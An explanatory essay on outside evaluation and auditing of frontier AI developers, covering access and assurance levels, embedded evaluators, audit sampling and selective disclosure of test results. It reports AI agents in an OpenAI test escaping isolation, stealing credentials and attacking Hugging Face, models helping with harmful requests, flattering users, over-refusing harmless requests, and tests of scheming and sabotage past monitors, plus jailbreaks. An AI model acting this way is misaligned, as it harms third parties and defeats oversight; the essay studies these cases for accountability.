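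Even government testers with expertise and official standing aren't guaranteed access. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that UK AISI took six hours to find a universal jailbreak in OpenAI's GPT-5.5, meaning one that works across many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem before launch, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version of the safeguards, so the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

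Governments can also go to court, where a judge can order a company to hand over documents. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and the state's attorney general alleges 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Lawsuits are slow and usually start after something has gone wrong.

### Levels of access

"We gave outside experts access" can describe very different amounts of access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have.

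With black-box access, evaluators send prompts and read the answers and sometimes the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal values, such as the probability of each possible next word. With white-box access, evaluators can examine all the internal values and fine-tune the model.

Access to a model's output probabilities matters most for rare behaviour. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, an evaluator with black-box access needs about 30,000 tries to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. An evaluator who can read the probabilities can calculate how likely that answer is without waiting for it to appear. These probabilities can also help someone work out the model's size and design, which is one reason developers withhold them.

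Evaluators often lack information and time too. An evaluator who doesn't know which safeguards were on can't tell whether safe behaviour comes from the model or the safeguards. According to the paper, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and UK AISI each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. At the other end of the paper's scale, evaluators get more than 20 working days, enough to design new tests and repeat any that went wrong.

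Charnock and colleagues combine these into three levels:

- **AL1** is black-box access with minimal information, for minor updates and low-risk models.
- **AL2** is grey-box access with substantial information, for a clear jump in ability.
- **AL3** is white-box access with comprehensive information, for a very large jump or a release decision that depends on the result.

They match these levels to the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which asks for "appropriate" access without defining it in practical terms. They interpret the code's references to "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes as AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively. A company could therefore advertise "best practice" access while giving evaluators the lowest of the three levels, so stating the numbered level would be more informative.

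### Levels of assurance

Access is only useful for the conclusions it supports. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be:

| Level | Time and access | What it supports | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; API access to several versions, some private information | Conclusions about one system, with heavy reliance on the company's word | Yes |
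| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, internal records, interviews across departments | Conclusions about systems and company practices; can catch honest mistakes | Expected by mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access and authority to examine anything | Greater confidence about the whole company, including about possible deception | Not yet |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks of systems, hardware and management | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet |

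The paper recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and, soon, AAL-2 for the leading companies. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and checks whether the audited model matches the one on sale. But both AAL-1 and AAL-2 are less likely to catch fraud than error. A signed opinion at AAL-1 could support the statement that one version of C's model gave 460 safe answers, but not that C is a safe company.

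Brundage and colleagues give several reasons for auditing a whole company. The auditor may examine the best-behaved model and miss a riskier one used internally. The company may change a filter or add a tool after the audit. Parts that are safe separately may be dangerous together, and a well-protected public API doesn't protect the weights if thieves can reach them another way. They also want auditors to see records of computing power, because a large unexplained amount may point to a model the auditor hasn't heard of.

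Many of the co-authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments and would benefit from more demand for them. The levels are still useful because they let a reader ask what an audit could have found. But a company could easily misuse them by printing "AAL-2" on a report after choosing which records the auditor saw.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and software. OpenAI then gave three outside investigators access. Two were from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, another non-profit.

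According to a summary by the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found an unauthorised channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, running code on its servers, stealing internal credentials and copying private code. Agents also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's systems.

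Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three investigators first had two days on site and returned twice, for a total of six days. To read 70,000 messages in six eight-hour days, each would have needed to read about eight a minute. They gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they warned in their report had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' analysis often lacked key details or was wrong or overconfident.

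Mother Jones fairly concludes that the investigation wasn't exactly a complete study, but the investigators published its limits themselves. The counts of agents and messages are probably reliable, because a program can produce them. Claims about what the agents were trying to do depend on interpretation, so the weakness of the AI readers affects them more. The six-day investigation was also much shorter than the "few weeks" of an AAL-1 audit, although the investigators saw internal records that an ordinary AAL-1 audit might not include.

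The case also supports embedding evaluators. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo sells evaluation services, but the argument about timing doesn't depend on that.

### How many records to check

A checker who can't read everything can draw a random sample. Suppose the example group's graders got a share f of the answers wrong. The chance that one randomly drawn answer has the right grade is 1 − f, and the chance that n of them all do is about (1 − f)ⁿ. If the checker wants at most a 5 per cent chance of missing the problem completely, she needs

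n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f)

rounded up. For an error rate of 5 per cent, n is 59. For 1 per cent, it is 299.

The group grades 2,000 answers each round, 500 from each of four models. If 100 grades are wrong, the checker has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one mistake by checking 59 records. She needs 299 records for the same chance if only 20 grades are wrong. The formula assumes that the full set of records is much larger than the sample, so it slightly overstates how many she needs. With 2,000 records in total, about 277 would be enough to give her that chance when 20 grades are wrong.

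A sample can contain no errors even when the full set does. If 2 per cent of the grades are wrong, a sample of 59 records will miss them all about 30 per cent of the time. Errors can also cluster in one company's results. Twenty wrong grades are 1 per cent of the whole round, but if they all concern C's model, they are 4 per cent of C's answers. Someone who suspects C would probably find one by checking only 74 of C's 500 records.

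The sample size should depend on how many grading errors would change the outcome. The pass mark is 475. B scored 485 and would fail if 11 of its "safe" answers, or 2.2 per cent of the total, were unsafe, so the checker needs to sample 135 records. A scored 480 and would fail with six errors, so the checker needs to sample 249. D scored 475, so a single wrong grade would turn its pass into a fail, and the checker should regrade all 500 of its answers.

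The formula works only for random records, so the auditor has to draw them, as with the hidden questions. Otherwise the group could pick 299 correct ones. The group should first publish a hash commitment to all 2,000 records, so that it can't correct them after learning which ones the auditor wants. The auditor also has to count the records, because every remaining record could be accurate even if the group had deleted 30 of C's failures beforehand. The auditor could find the gap by comparing the 470 answers the group kept with the 500 questions in C's own log of requests.

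Honest graders disagree about borderline answers, so a mistake doesn't prove cheating. The direction of the mistakes is better evidence. If honest errors were as likely to hurt A as to help it, ten in a row in A's favour would happen by luck about once in a thousand times.

The same method would help investigators who rely on AI summaries. If they checked 59 random summaries by hand and all were accurate, they could say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 5 per cent of all the summaries were wrong.

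### The September pledges and what followed

In September 2026 Amodei pledged to put independent evaluators inside Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* says the evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's and could watch training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and uses its models. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised "employee-like access".

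By early December, both companies had started something:

| Developer | Evaluator | What it examines | Known terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks and safety practices | Six people with employee-level access |
| Anthropic | Faculty, part of Accenture | Not settled when announced | Anthropic pays |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer | Six people for four months |
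| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in one large training run | Access to records of that run |
| OpenAI | Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, unpaid |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closest to the pledge. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* collected reactions to it in October. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs welcomed the step but thought six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Anthropic had compared the evaluators to bank examiners, and Krell pointed out that large banks have whole teams of examiners.

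OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced its four evaluators on 16 November. Their access is narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not "employee-level" or "employee-like". Transluce's staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI hasn't released, and read selected tests and many transcripts. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

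UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo can see relevant code, data and training results, and can question intermediate versions of a model. But OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages. Those messages might show that engineers had worries that never reached an official document. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to meet other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

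The dispute grew in December. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, who said OpenAI had treated the assignment as "one part of one model's training". An OpenAI employee answered that this part was the entire training run of an upcoming frontier model, according to Elbadil's *هل أصبحت وعود الشفافية في أوبن إيه آي مجرد حبر على ورق* (2026). Both descriptions could be accurate, but Apollo Research had announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that the team would also study OpenAI's tests and its internal use of models, which even a complete training run doesn't cover.

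In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the four projects but notes that none of them examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. This may be the largest gap, because outsiders can't check compliance by buying access to the model. OpenAI has given outsiders more access than it had to, but it hasn't kept Altman's promise.

### Who chooses, who pays and who edits

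An auditor who depends on the audited company for her next contract has a reason to be lenient. The company can also approach several auditors before choosing one. If it approaches five, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of being lenient, it has about a 67 per cent chance of finding at least one lenient auditor.

Accenture already ran a joint business group with Anthropic when Anthropic chose it as its first embedded evaluator, Tom's Guide reports. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Nothing suggests that Accenture has softened a finding, but outsiders would have trouble telling if it did.

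Transluce avoids part of the problem by taking no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. OpenAI still approves the staff, and somebody else has to pay their salaries. Brundage and colleagues suggest disclosing financial ties, standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They also propose a body to oversee auditors, with standards that the government approves. SAFA plans to certify auditors, but if the companies ran it alone, they would choose who may inspect them.

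In the example group, an independent trustee could pick the auditor and pay her from money the members deposit in advance. Her three-year term would not be renewable, so she could not expect another contract. If the group dismissed her early, it would have to publish the reason and her reply.

Companies can undo the benefits of giving evaluators access if they control what the evaluators publish. According to unnamed people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over evaluators' reports in early October. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, had said in September that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". Anthropic said the unnamed people's account didn't describe all its talks. It said evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but it reserved the right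 to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

Redactions can still remove the evidence that makes a finding believable. Apollo can publish its own conclusions, but OpenAI can remove the evidence behind them for confidentiality. It can't remove evidence just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from OpenAI employees unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. OpenAI could therefore keep an awkward remark out of the report by declining to confirm it, although Apollo could disclose the refusal.

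Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This delay needs a fixed limit, like the example group's 90 days.

Transluce's terms include some good remedies. It will publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted findings. But the contract bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public wouldn't learn of bad behavior that the committee had been told about in such a model. The example group could instead let its trustee decide on disputed redactions within 14 days, and publish the number and length of the passages removed.

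An audit of only one model has a similar weakness. C could offer its mildest model and keep a more capable one for its engineers. The auditor should start with a list of every model in use, check it against C's computing records, and choose for herself which to audit. Her report should also give an expiry date and list the changes that would invalidate it sooner.

Some measures that protect trade secrets would make a group harder to audit. The companies have discussed having employees watch the evaluators, and barring people embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. An observer may discourage an engineer from speaking freely. The second rule would stop one person from comparing A's treatment with D's, a comparison that auditing a group requires. Separate teams could instead examine the members, and a lead auditor who sees only their findings could compare them.

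### Protecting testers and employees

Outside researchers without a contract take a legal risk when they look for flaws. Trying to get a dangerous answer from a model may break the developer's terms of use, and the developer can close their accounts or sue. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) reports that many speakers at a workshop wanted "safe harbours", legal protection for testers who act in good faith. Software companies already have reporting channels and rewards for people who find security flaws. Brundage and colleagues support safe harbours if the testers follow established practices, since a blanket exemption could also protect careless work.

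Employees who talk to outside evaluators may risk their jobs. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), which reprints a CNBC report, says two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages. Balesni also says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If that fear is widespread, it weakens every evaluation that relies on interviews, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

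California's SB 53 protects employees who work on serious safety incidents if they report a grave danger or a breach of the law to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the authority to act. It doesn't mention outside evaluators. The example group's charter could fill this gap by forbidding members to punish anyone for answering an auditor's questions truthfully. The trustee could take a penalty from the deposit of any member that broke this rule.

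### Rules that would make access compulsory

The European code has the most developed rules on access, and its signatories commit to giving outside evaluators appropriate access, information and time. Signing is voluntary, though it helps a company show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Because "appropriate" is so open to interpretation, a regulator and a developer could disagree about whether five days with a black-box model were enough.

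California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would publish their details and let people report misconduct. A register like this would help outsiders check who an auditor is, but enrolling wouldn't show that she was competent or that a developer had let her see anything.

Amodei's November proposal for federal legislation would go further and require both testing and embedded evaluators. Government agencies or licensed third parties would run the tests, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), and the government could block models it considered unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A developer could then no longer end the contract in response to an unwelcome question. The proposal is only an outline, and it comes from the head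 of one of the companies it would cover. Congress would have to decide who licenses the testers, who pays them and what they may publish.

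## Reporting results without hiding the bad ones

Most outsiders will never read a testing group's transcripts or minutes. They see only what the group publishes, and it can mislead them without publishing anything false. If C's model takes the test three times and the group reports only the best score, that score may be accurate, and an enclave and an auditor can both be used to verify it. Publishing favourable results and omitting the rest is called selective disclosure. Outsiders can ask for a missing result only if they know it exists.

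### Why silence can count as bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that staying silent may not protect anyone. Suppose outsiders know that every member took a test, and that scores are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). A member can publish its score or say nothing, but it can't publish a false one.

If everyone stayed silent, outsiders would assume an average score of 0.5, so any member with a higher score would gain by publishing it. The members still silent must then have scores below 0.5, so outsiders assume an average of 0.25. Then a member with a score of 0.3 would also gain by publishing. This continues until only a member with the worst possible score has nothing to gain by publishing.

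Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that this breaks down if a result may not exist. A member that did badly can then pass for one that never took the test. Let q be the probability that a member has a result, and suppose that members with scores below t stay silent. A silent member either has no result (probability 1 − q, expected score 1/2) or is hiding one (probability qt, average score t/2). Outsiders who know this will estimate a silent member's score as

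[(1 − q)/2 + qt²/2] / [(1 − q) + qt]

A member that scored exactly t gains nothing by publishing and loses nothing, so this estimate must equal t. Rearranging gives

qt² + 2(1 − q)t − (1 − q) = 0

| Probability that a result exists (q) | Scores that stay hidden | Share of silent members that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Below 0.41 | 29% |
| 0.9 | Below 0.24 | 68% |
| 0.99 | Below 0.09 | 90% |
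| 1 | None | – |

When only half the members have results, a member can hide a poor score without standing out, because many others have nothing to report. When 90 per cent have results, a smaller share of scores stays hidden, and outsiders have much more reason to suspect a member that reports nothing. The exact numbers assume that scores are evenly spread, but the pattern holds without that assumption.

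The theory also assumes that readers are suspicious enough of missing results, and people often aren't. In laboratory experiments by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin (*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, 2021), players tended to withhold poor results, and the other players overestimated the results they hadn't seen. A testing group should therefore print "finished, score withheld" next to a member's name instead of leaving the row out.

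### The run register

A run register lists every test run that was started, even if its result is never published. Each entry gives the developer, the start time, how the run ended, and hashes of the test and of the model's configuration. In the example group, the independent trustee makes the entry in the append-only log before releasing the questions, so C can't look at its score and then decide that the run was only a rehearsal.

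A register shows outsiders which members took the test, so q is 1 for those that did and 0 for those that didn't. If C finished a run and no score appears, readers can suspect that the score was bad. The register therefore makes bad results harder to hide even if the scores stay private, and it reveals no test questions or weaknesses that an attacker could use.

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Erick Turner and colleagues, 2008) examined 74 trials that drug companies had registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency judged 38 of them positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and only three were published as clearly negative or doubtful. A doctor who read the journals would have thought that 94 per cent of the trials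 had succeeded, when the agency's figure was 51 per cent. The register existed throughout, but doctors read the journals instead, so a testing group should put the list of runs on the same page as the scores.

The register has to count runs by developer as well as by model, or C could enter ten nearly identical models under ten names. It can't cover tests C runs on its own computers with its own questions, but those matter less while C has no copy of the hidden test.

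An announcement can work as a small register of planned assessments. ITPro reports that OpenAI named its four embedded evaluators and their topics before the work was finished, and that one of them, METR, is to carry out two assessments. Outsiders therefore know of five assessments and can ask about any that never leads to a report.

### Choosing the best of ten

Suppose C builds ten equally good versions of a model, enters them all and publishes the highest score. The scores will differ by luck alone. If the chance that one version scores below x is F(x), the chance that all ten do is F(x)¹⁰. If the scores follow a bell curve, the highest of the ten will be, on average, about 1.54 standard deviations above the true level.

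For a model that typically gives 460 safe answers out of 500, one standard deviation is about six questions, so the best of ten versions would score about 469. The chance of reaching the pass mark of 475 by luck rises from about 0.6 per cent with one version to about 6 per cent with ten. The best score exceeds the typical score by an average of 0.85 standard deviations with three versions, about 1.5 with ten and 2.25 with fifty, so C gets more than half the benefit of ten versions from the first three. Limiting the number of entries therefore helps less than publishing every score.

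The public ranking Chatbot Arena gave companies this opportunity. Visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that accounts for each opponent's strength.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Some companies tested several unreleased versions at once and didn't have to publish the scores of those they dropped. Between January and March 2025, the researchers found 27 such versions from Meta and 10 from Google on the main ranking. Another 16 on the image ranking brought Meta's total to 43. The researchers found none from university laboratories. They couldn't see the private scores, so they don't know whether Meta released its best performer.

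They also tried the method themselves, entering two identical copies of a small model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other companies' models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. The paper's figures for its simulations are less consistent, with a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another.

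Arena, the company that runs the ranking, replied that any developer may test as many versions as Arena's system can handle, and that it has published its rules on unreleased models since March 2024. Arena calculates that testing 50 versions adds only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage fades as new votes come in. In its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objects that the paper's simulation mixes up luck with real differences between versions. It argues that the effect of luck fades, and that helping a company find its best version is part of a benchmark's job.

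The operators are probably right about the size of the effect. Each of the identical copies had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. But a company that tests many versions can choose one that scored well by chance, and its launch may make the news before the new votes arrive. A model that pleases Arena's voters also isn't necessarily better at anything else. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on more Arena data, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objects that an AI grader judged that test, not human voters.

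Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was disappointed that Arena's first response did not address the point about cherry-picking. He adds that the unpublished scores would have helped people judge how good these companies are at building models.

Singh and colleagues ask Arena to publish every score permanently and suggest limiting each company to three private versions at a time. They also found that 205 models had almost stopped appearing in contests, though Arena had officially listed only 47 as retired. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise, and they disclose this.

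The ranking's operator, then called LMArena, adopted some of this in its September 2025 rules (LMArena, 2025). The site now publishes a list of retired models and a record of changes to its methods. If it tested a model before release, it marks the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. But companies may still test several versions and receive the results privately, so outsiders can't tell how many scores went unpublished.

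A hidden safety test needs stricter rules than Arena, where new votes can correct a lucky score. A lucky score on a 500-question safety test stands until the group runs another test.

### Five ways to publish a score

A group that publishes every result still has to decide how much of each to show.

| Form | What outsiders learn | How a bad result can still hide |
|---|---|---|
| Named | Which model failed, and by how much | The group leaves out some runs |
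| Anonymised | The range of scores | Customers and regulators can't tell whose model failed |
| Averaged | Whether the group as a whole is improving | Good scores offset a bad one |
| Delayed | Everything, but later | The developer may have replaced the model by then |
| Redacted | The score without some of the details | The missing passage may explain how serious the failure was |

Named scores suit the example group best, since its 90-day delay already allows time for repairs. Redacting the wording of an attack is reasonable, as long as the group marks each redaction. OpenAI told Reuters that evaluators can say whether it made major redactions, according to The Indian Express. Such a disclosure at least tells readers that something is missing, but OpenAI could argue that a given redaction isn't "major".

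Averages are the easiest results to misread. Suppose 100 of the 500 questions are about hacking, and the four members' models fail 12 per cent of them on average. If D left the group, the average could fall to just over 9 per cent even though no model had improved.

### How a small group gives itself away

The other members can work out D's result before anyone publishes a score. A, B and C know that their own models failed 6, 10 and 12 per cent of the hacking questions, so D's model must have failed 20 per cent to bring the average to 12. Outsiders can do the same calculation if A, B and C publish their scores. Disclosure theory predicts that these three will publish, because each did as well as the average or better.

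Rounding the average hardly helps. If "12 per cent" could mean anything from 11.5 to 12.5, D's figure still lies between 18 and 22. A change in the average can also reveal a new member's result. If the average rises from 12 to 13 when E joins and the others' figures stay the same, E's model failed 17 per cent.

Statistical agencies sometimes use differential privacy, which adds random noise to a published figure so that no single contributor has much effect on it. The noise has to be large enough to hide the biggest change that one member's result could make to the average. With four members, that change is 25 percentage points. At a common setting (ε = 1), the published average would then have a mean error of 25 points, which makes it useless. With 100 members, the mean error would be one point. A small group can't have both an accurate average and private scores, so it should decide openly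 which it wants.

Removing a provider's name often fails to hide its identity, and the reason can be as simple as another version of the paper including the name. The conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* says that "one provider" tested 27 private versions of its model, but the public April 2025 version of the paper names Meta.

### The UK institute's unnamed models

UK AISI has published anonymised results since its early days. In May 2024 it reported on five models, labelled Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow, and found all five highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) drew on tests of more than 30 models over about two years, again without saying which model got which result. In one comparison of two models released six months apart, testers took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for questions about biological misuse in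 the earlier model and more than seven hours in the later one.

A legislator can learn from this result that safeguards can improve a lot in half a year. But because the models are unnamed, a hospital can't use it to decide which one to buy, and it puts no pressure on the company whose safeguards lasted 10 minutes. The institute may have had to accept anonymity to get access, since it has mostly depended on developers' cooperation. It has named models elsewhere, such as GPT-5.5.

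Unlike a single score, a trend can be skewed by changes in which models are tested. If the institute tested more models from careful companies in the second year than in the first, the trend line would rise even if no company had improved. Publishing the number of models and developers behind each point would help readers judge this, and with 30 models it would identify hardly anyone.

### A database that outsiders can only count

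The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) is an example of a closed group that publishes totals and little else. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded it in 2017. When one member finds a terrorist video or image, it can add a hash of the file to a shared database, and the others can check their own sites for copies. Unlike SHA-256 hashes, these hashes change little when a picture is slightly altered, so a cropped copy can still match.

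GIFCT said in its 2020 transparency report that the database held about 300,000 distinct hashes, for roughly 250,000 images and 50,000 videos. A year earlier it had reported more than 200,000 hashes. An outsider can't tell whether the database grew because terrorists published more, or because members searched harder or started adding milder material. The total also doesn't show how many entries are mistakes, such as news reports or recordings that document war crimes. Even someone with access to the database would see only codes, and would need the original files from the companies to judge the entries.

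The legal scholar evelyn douek criticised the arrangement in *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020). She accepted that platforms may need to cooperate against some material, but objected that a few powerful companies were setting a standard for everyone else without accountability. An error by one company can also spread to all the others.

GIFCT has a good reason to keep its hashes private, because a propagandist with a copy could edit a video until it no longer matched any of them. That reason doesn't apply to the error rate. An outside auditor could draw a random sample of entries, ask the companies for the originals and publish the share that didn't belong in the database.

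If an AI testing group announces only that "our members shared 40 warnings this year," outsiders can't tell whether the warnings cover 40 different jailbreaks or repeat a single one, which would be much less useful. The group should define what it counts, say how many separate flaws the warnings covered and how many led to a repair, and have an auditor check a sample.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic published about each other

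The joint exercise of summer 2025 went much further, because both companies published results under the models' real names. Each ran its internal tests on the other's public models, and both released their reports on 27 August.

OpenAI (2025) tested whether Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 obeyed their developer's instructions over a user's, resisted jailbreaks, avoided making up facts, and avoided scheming, meaning secretly working against the people in charge. In one test the developer's instructions contained a password, and users tried to trick the model into revealing it. Both Claude models and OpenAI's o3 got perfect scores. The Claude models did worse than o3 and o4-mini on jailbreaks. On factual questions, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the time, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made up more facts. In the scheming tests, o3 and Sonnet 4 did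 best.

In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini alongside two Anthropic models. A version of Claude played the user in about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. A second copy of Claude graded them, usually without being told which model it was grading. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with clearly harmful requests, such as planning attacks or making drugs. The simulated user sometimes gave a flimsy excuse but often gave none. Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users too readily), and some models eventually encouraged simulated users who seemed delusional. The researchers found no model "egregiously misaligned", and they judged o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned as Anthropic's own models.

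Both companies therefore published comparisons in which their own models lost, which neither would have done if it had wanted only an advertisement. Having a rival run the tests also removes one way to hide bad results, because OpenAI can't conceal a result that Anthropic has. But the two companies exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings, and each may have had a reason to go easy on the other in the hope of similar treatment. Each also chose which of its tests to run, and without a run register, outsiders can't tell whether either company started a test and left it out of its report.

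The scores support only rough comparisons, as both companies warn. Some of the trick conversations that OpenAI replayed to Claude were developed against particular models, and Claude may have different weaknesses. In one jailbreak test, the gap between Claude and o3 disappeared once OpenAI allowed for errors by its automatic grader. Bowman and colleagues call the absolute values of their main scores meaningless because they depend on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting prompts.

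Press coverage tends to drop such caveats. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that o3 behaved most robustly. That is accurate for misuse, but the article omits that o3 refused more harmless requests than any other model in Anthropic's tests. Mint wrote a year later that Anthropic's models had been more likely to deceive testers, although Anthropic's Sonnet 4 was one of the two best models in OpenAI's tests for scheming.

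Outsiders had some help in repeating the tests. Anthropic had been releasing test materials, including SHADE-Arena, which tests whether models can sabotage a task without a monitor noticing. OpenAI published examples of its prompts with the answers. But the version of Claude that played the user doesn't refuse harmful requests and isn't available to ordinary customers. Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that Anthropic soon withdrew the special access with relaxed safeguards, in a dispute over its terms of use.

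### The agreement that never took effect

The binding agreement reported in September 2026 would have made such tests a legal duty. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, wrote that the companies were still negotiating it, and Mint reported the same. Both relied on The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*, whose headline suggests instead that the companies had come close to a deal earlier. 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a short Chinese summary, says that the companies and their lawyers had discussed the agreement earlier in the year.

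Two days after Rai's article, Ehsan (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the companies had reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons". He was quoting a podcast's summary of the coverage, so his account is third-hand. Still, it fits The Information's headline better than the reports of continuing talks do.

Ehsan suggests some reasons of his own. A tester learns where a rival's model is weak and could use the model's answers to train a cheaper copy. A documented warning also creates a legal risk, because if Anthropic told OpenAI about a dangerous flaw and OpenAI released the model anyway, a victim's lawyer could use the warning in court. Elon Musk has said that the liability in such a case "would be enormous". Ehsan writes for investors and has no evidence that any of this ended the deal, but liability is a problem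 for the theory of disclosure. If silence about a known result looks bad, a company may prefer not to have the result. A run register can't list a test that nobody ran, so the charter has to require the tests.

Because the deal covered only models already on sale, the tests would have come too late to stop a dangerous release. If the promise not to keep each other's data meant deleting the transcripts, no auditor could have checked a disputed score later. An independent trustee could have kept an encrypted copy. The accounts of the deal also don't mention publication, so outsiders might have learned less from even a successful agreement than they did from the informal exercise.

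Companies have continued to cooperate in other ways that don't require them to publish scores. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* relays a Bloomberg report that senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff had proposed an antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyber and biological threats and loss of control over AI. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* reports that the White House accord commits its six signatories to regular meetings on safety standards, and also reports an antitrust lawsuit against four of them.

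### A results report for the example group

The example group publishes its report for the first quarter of its second year on 5 April, 90 days after the tests. The report starts with the run register.

| Run | Developer | Date | How it ended | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 5 January | Finished | 480 of 500 |
| 2 | B | 5 January | Finished | 485 of 500 |
| 3 | C | 5 January | Finished, below the pass mark of 475 | 460 of 500 |
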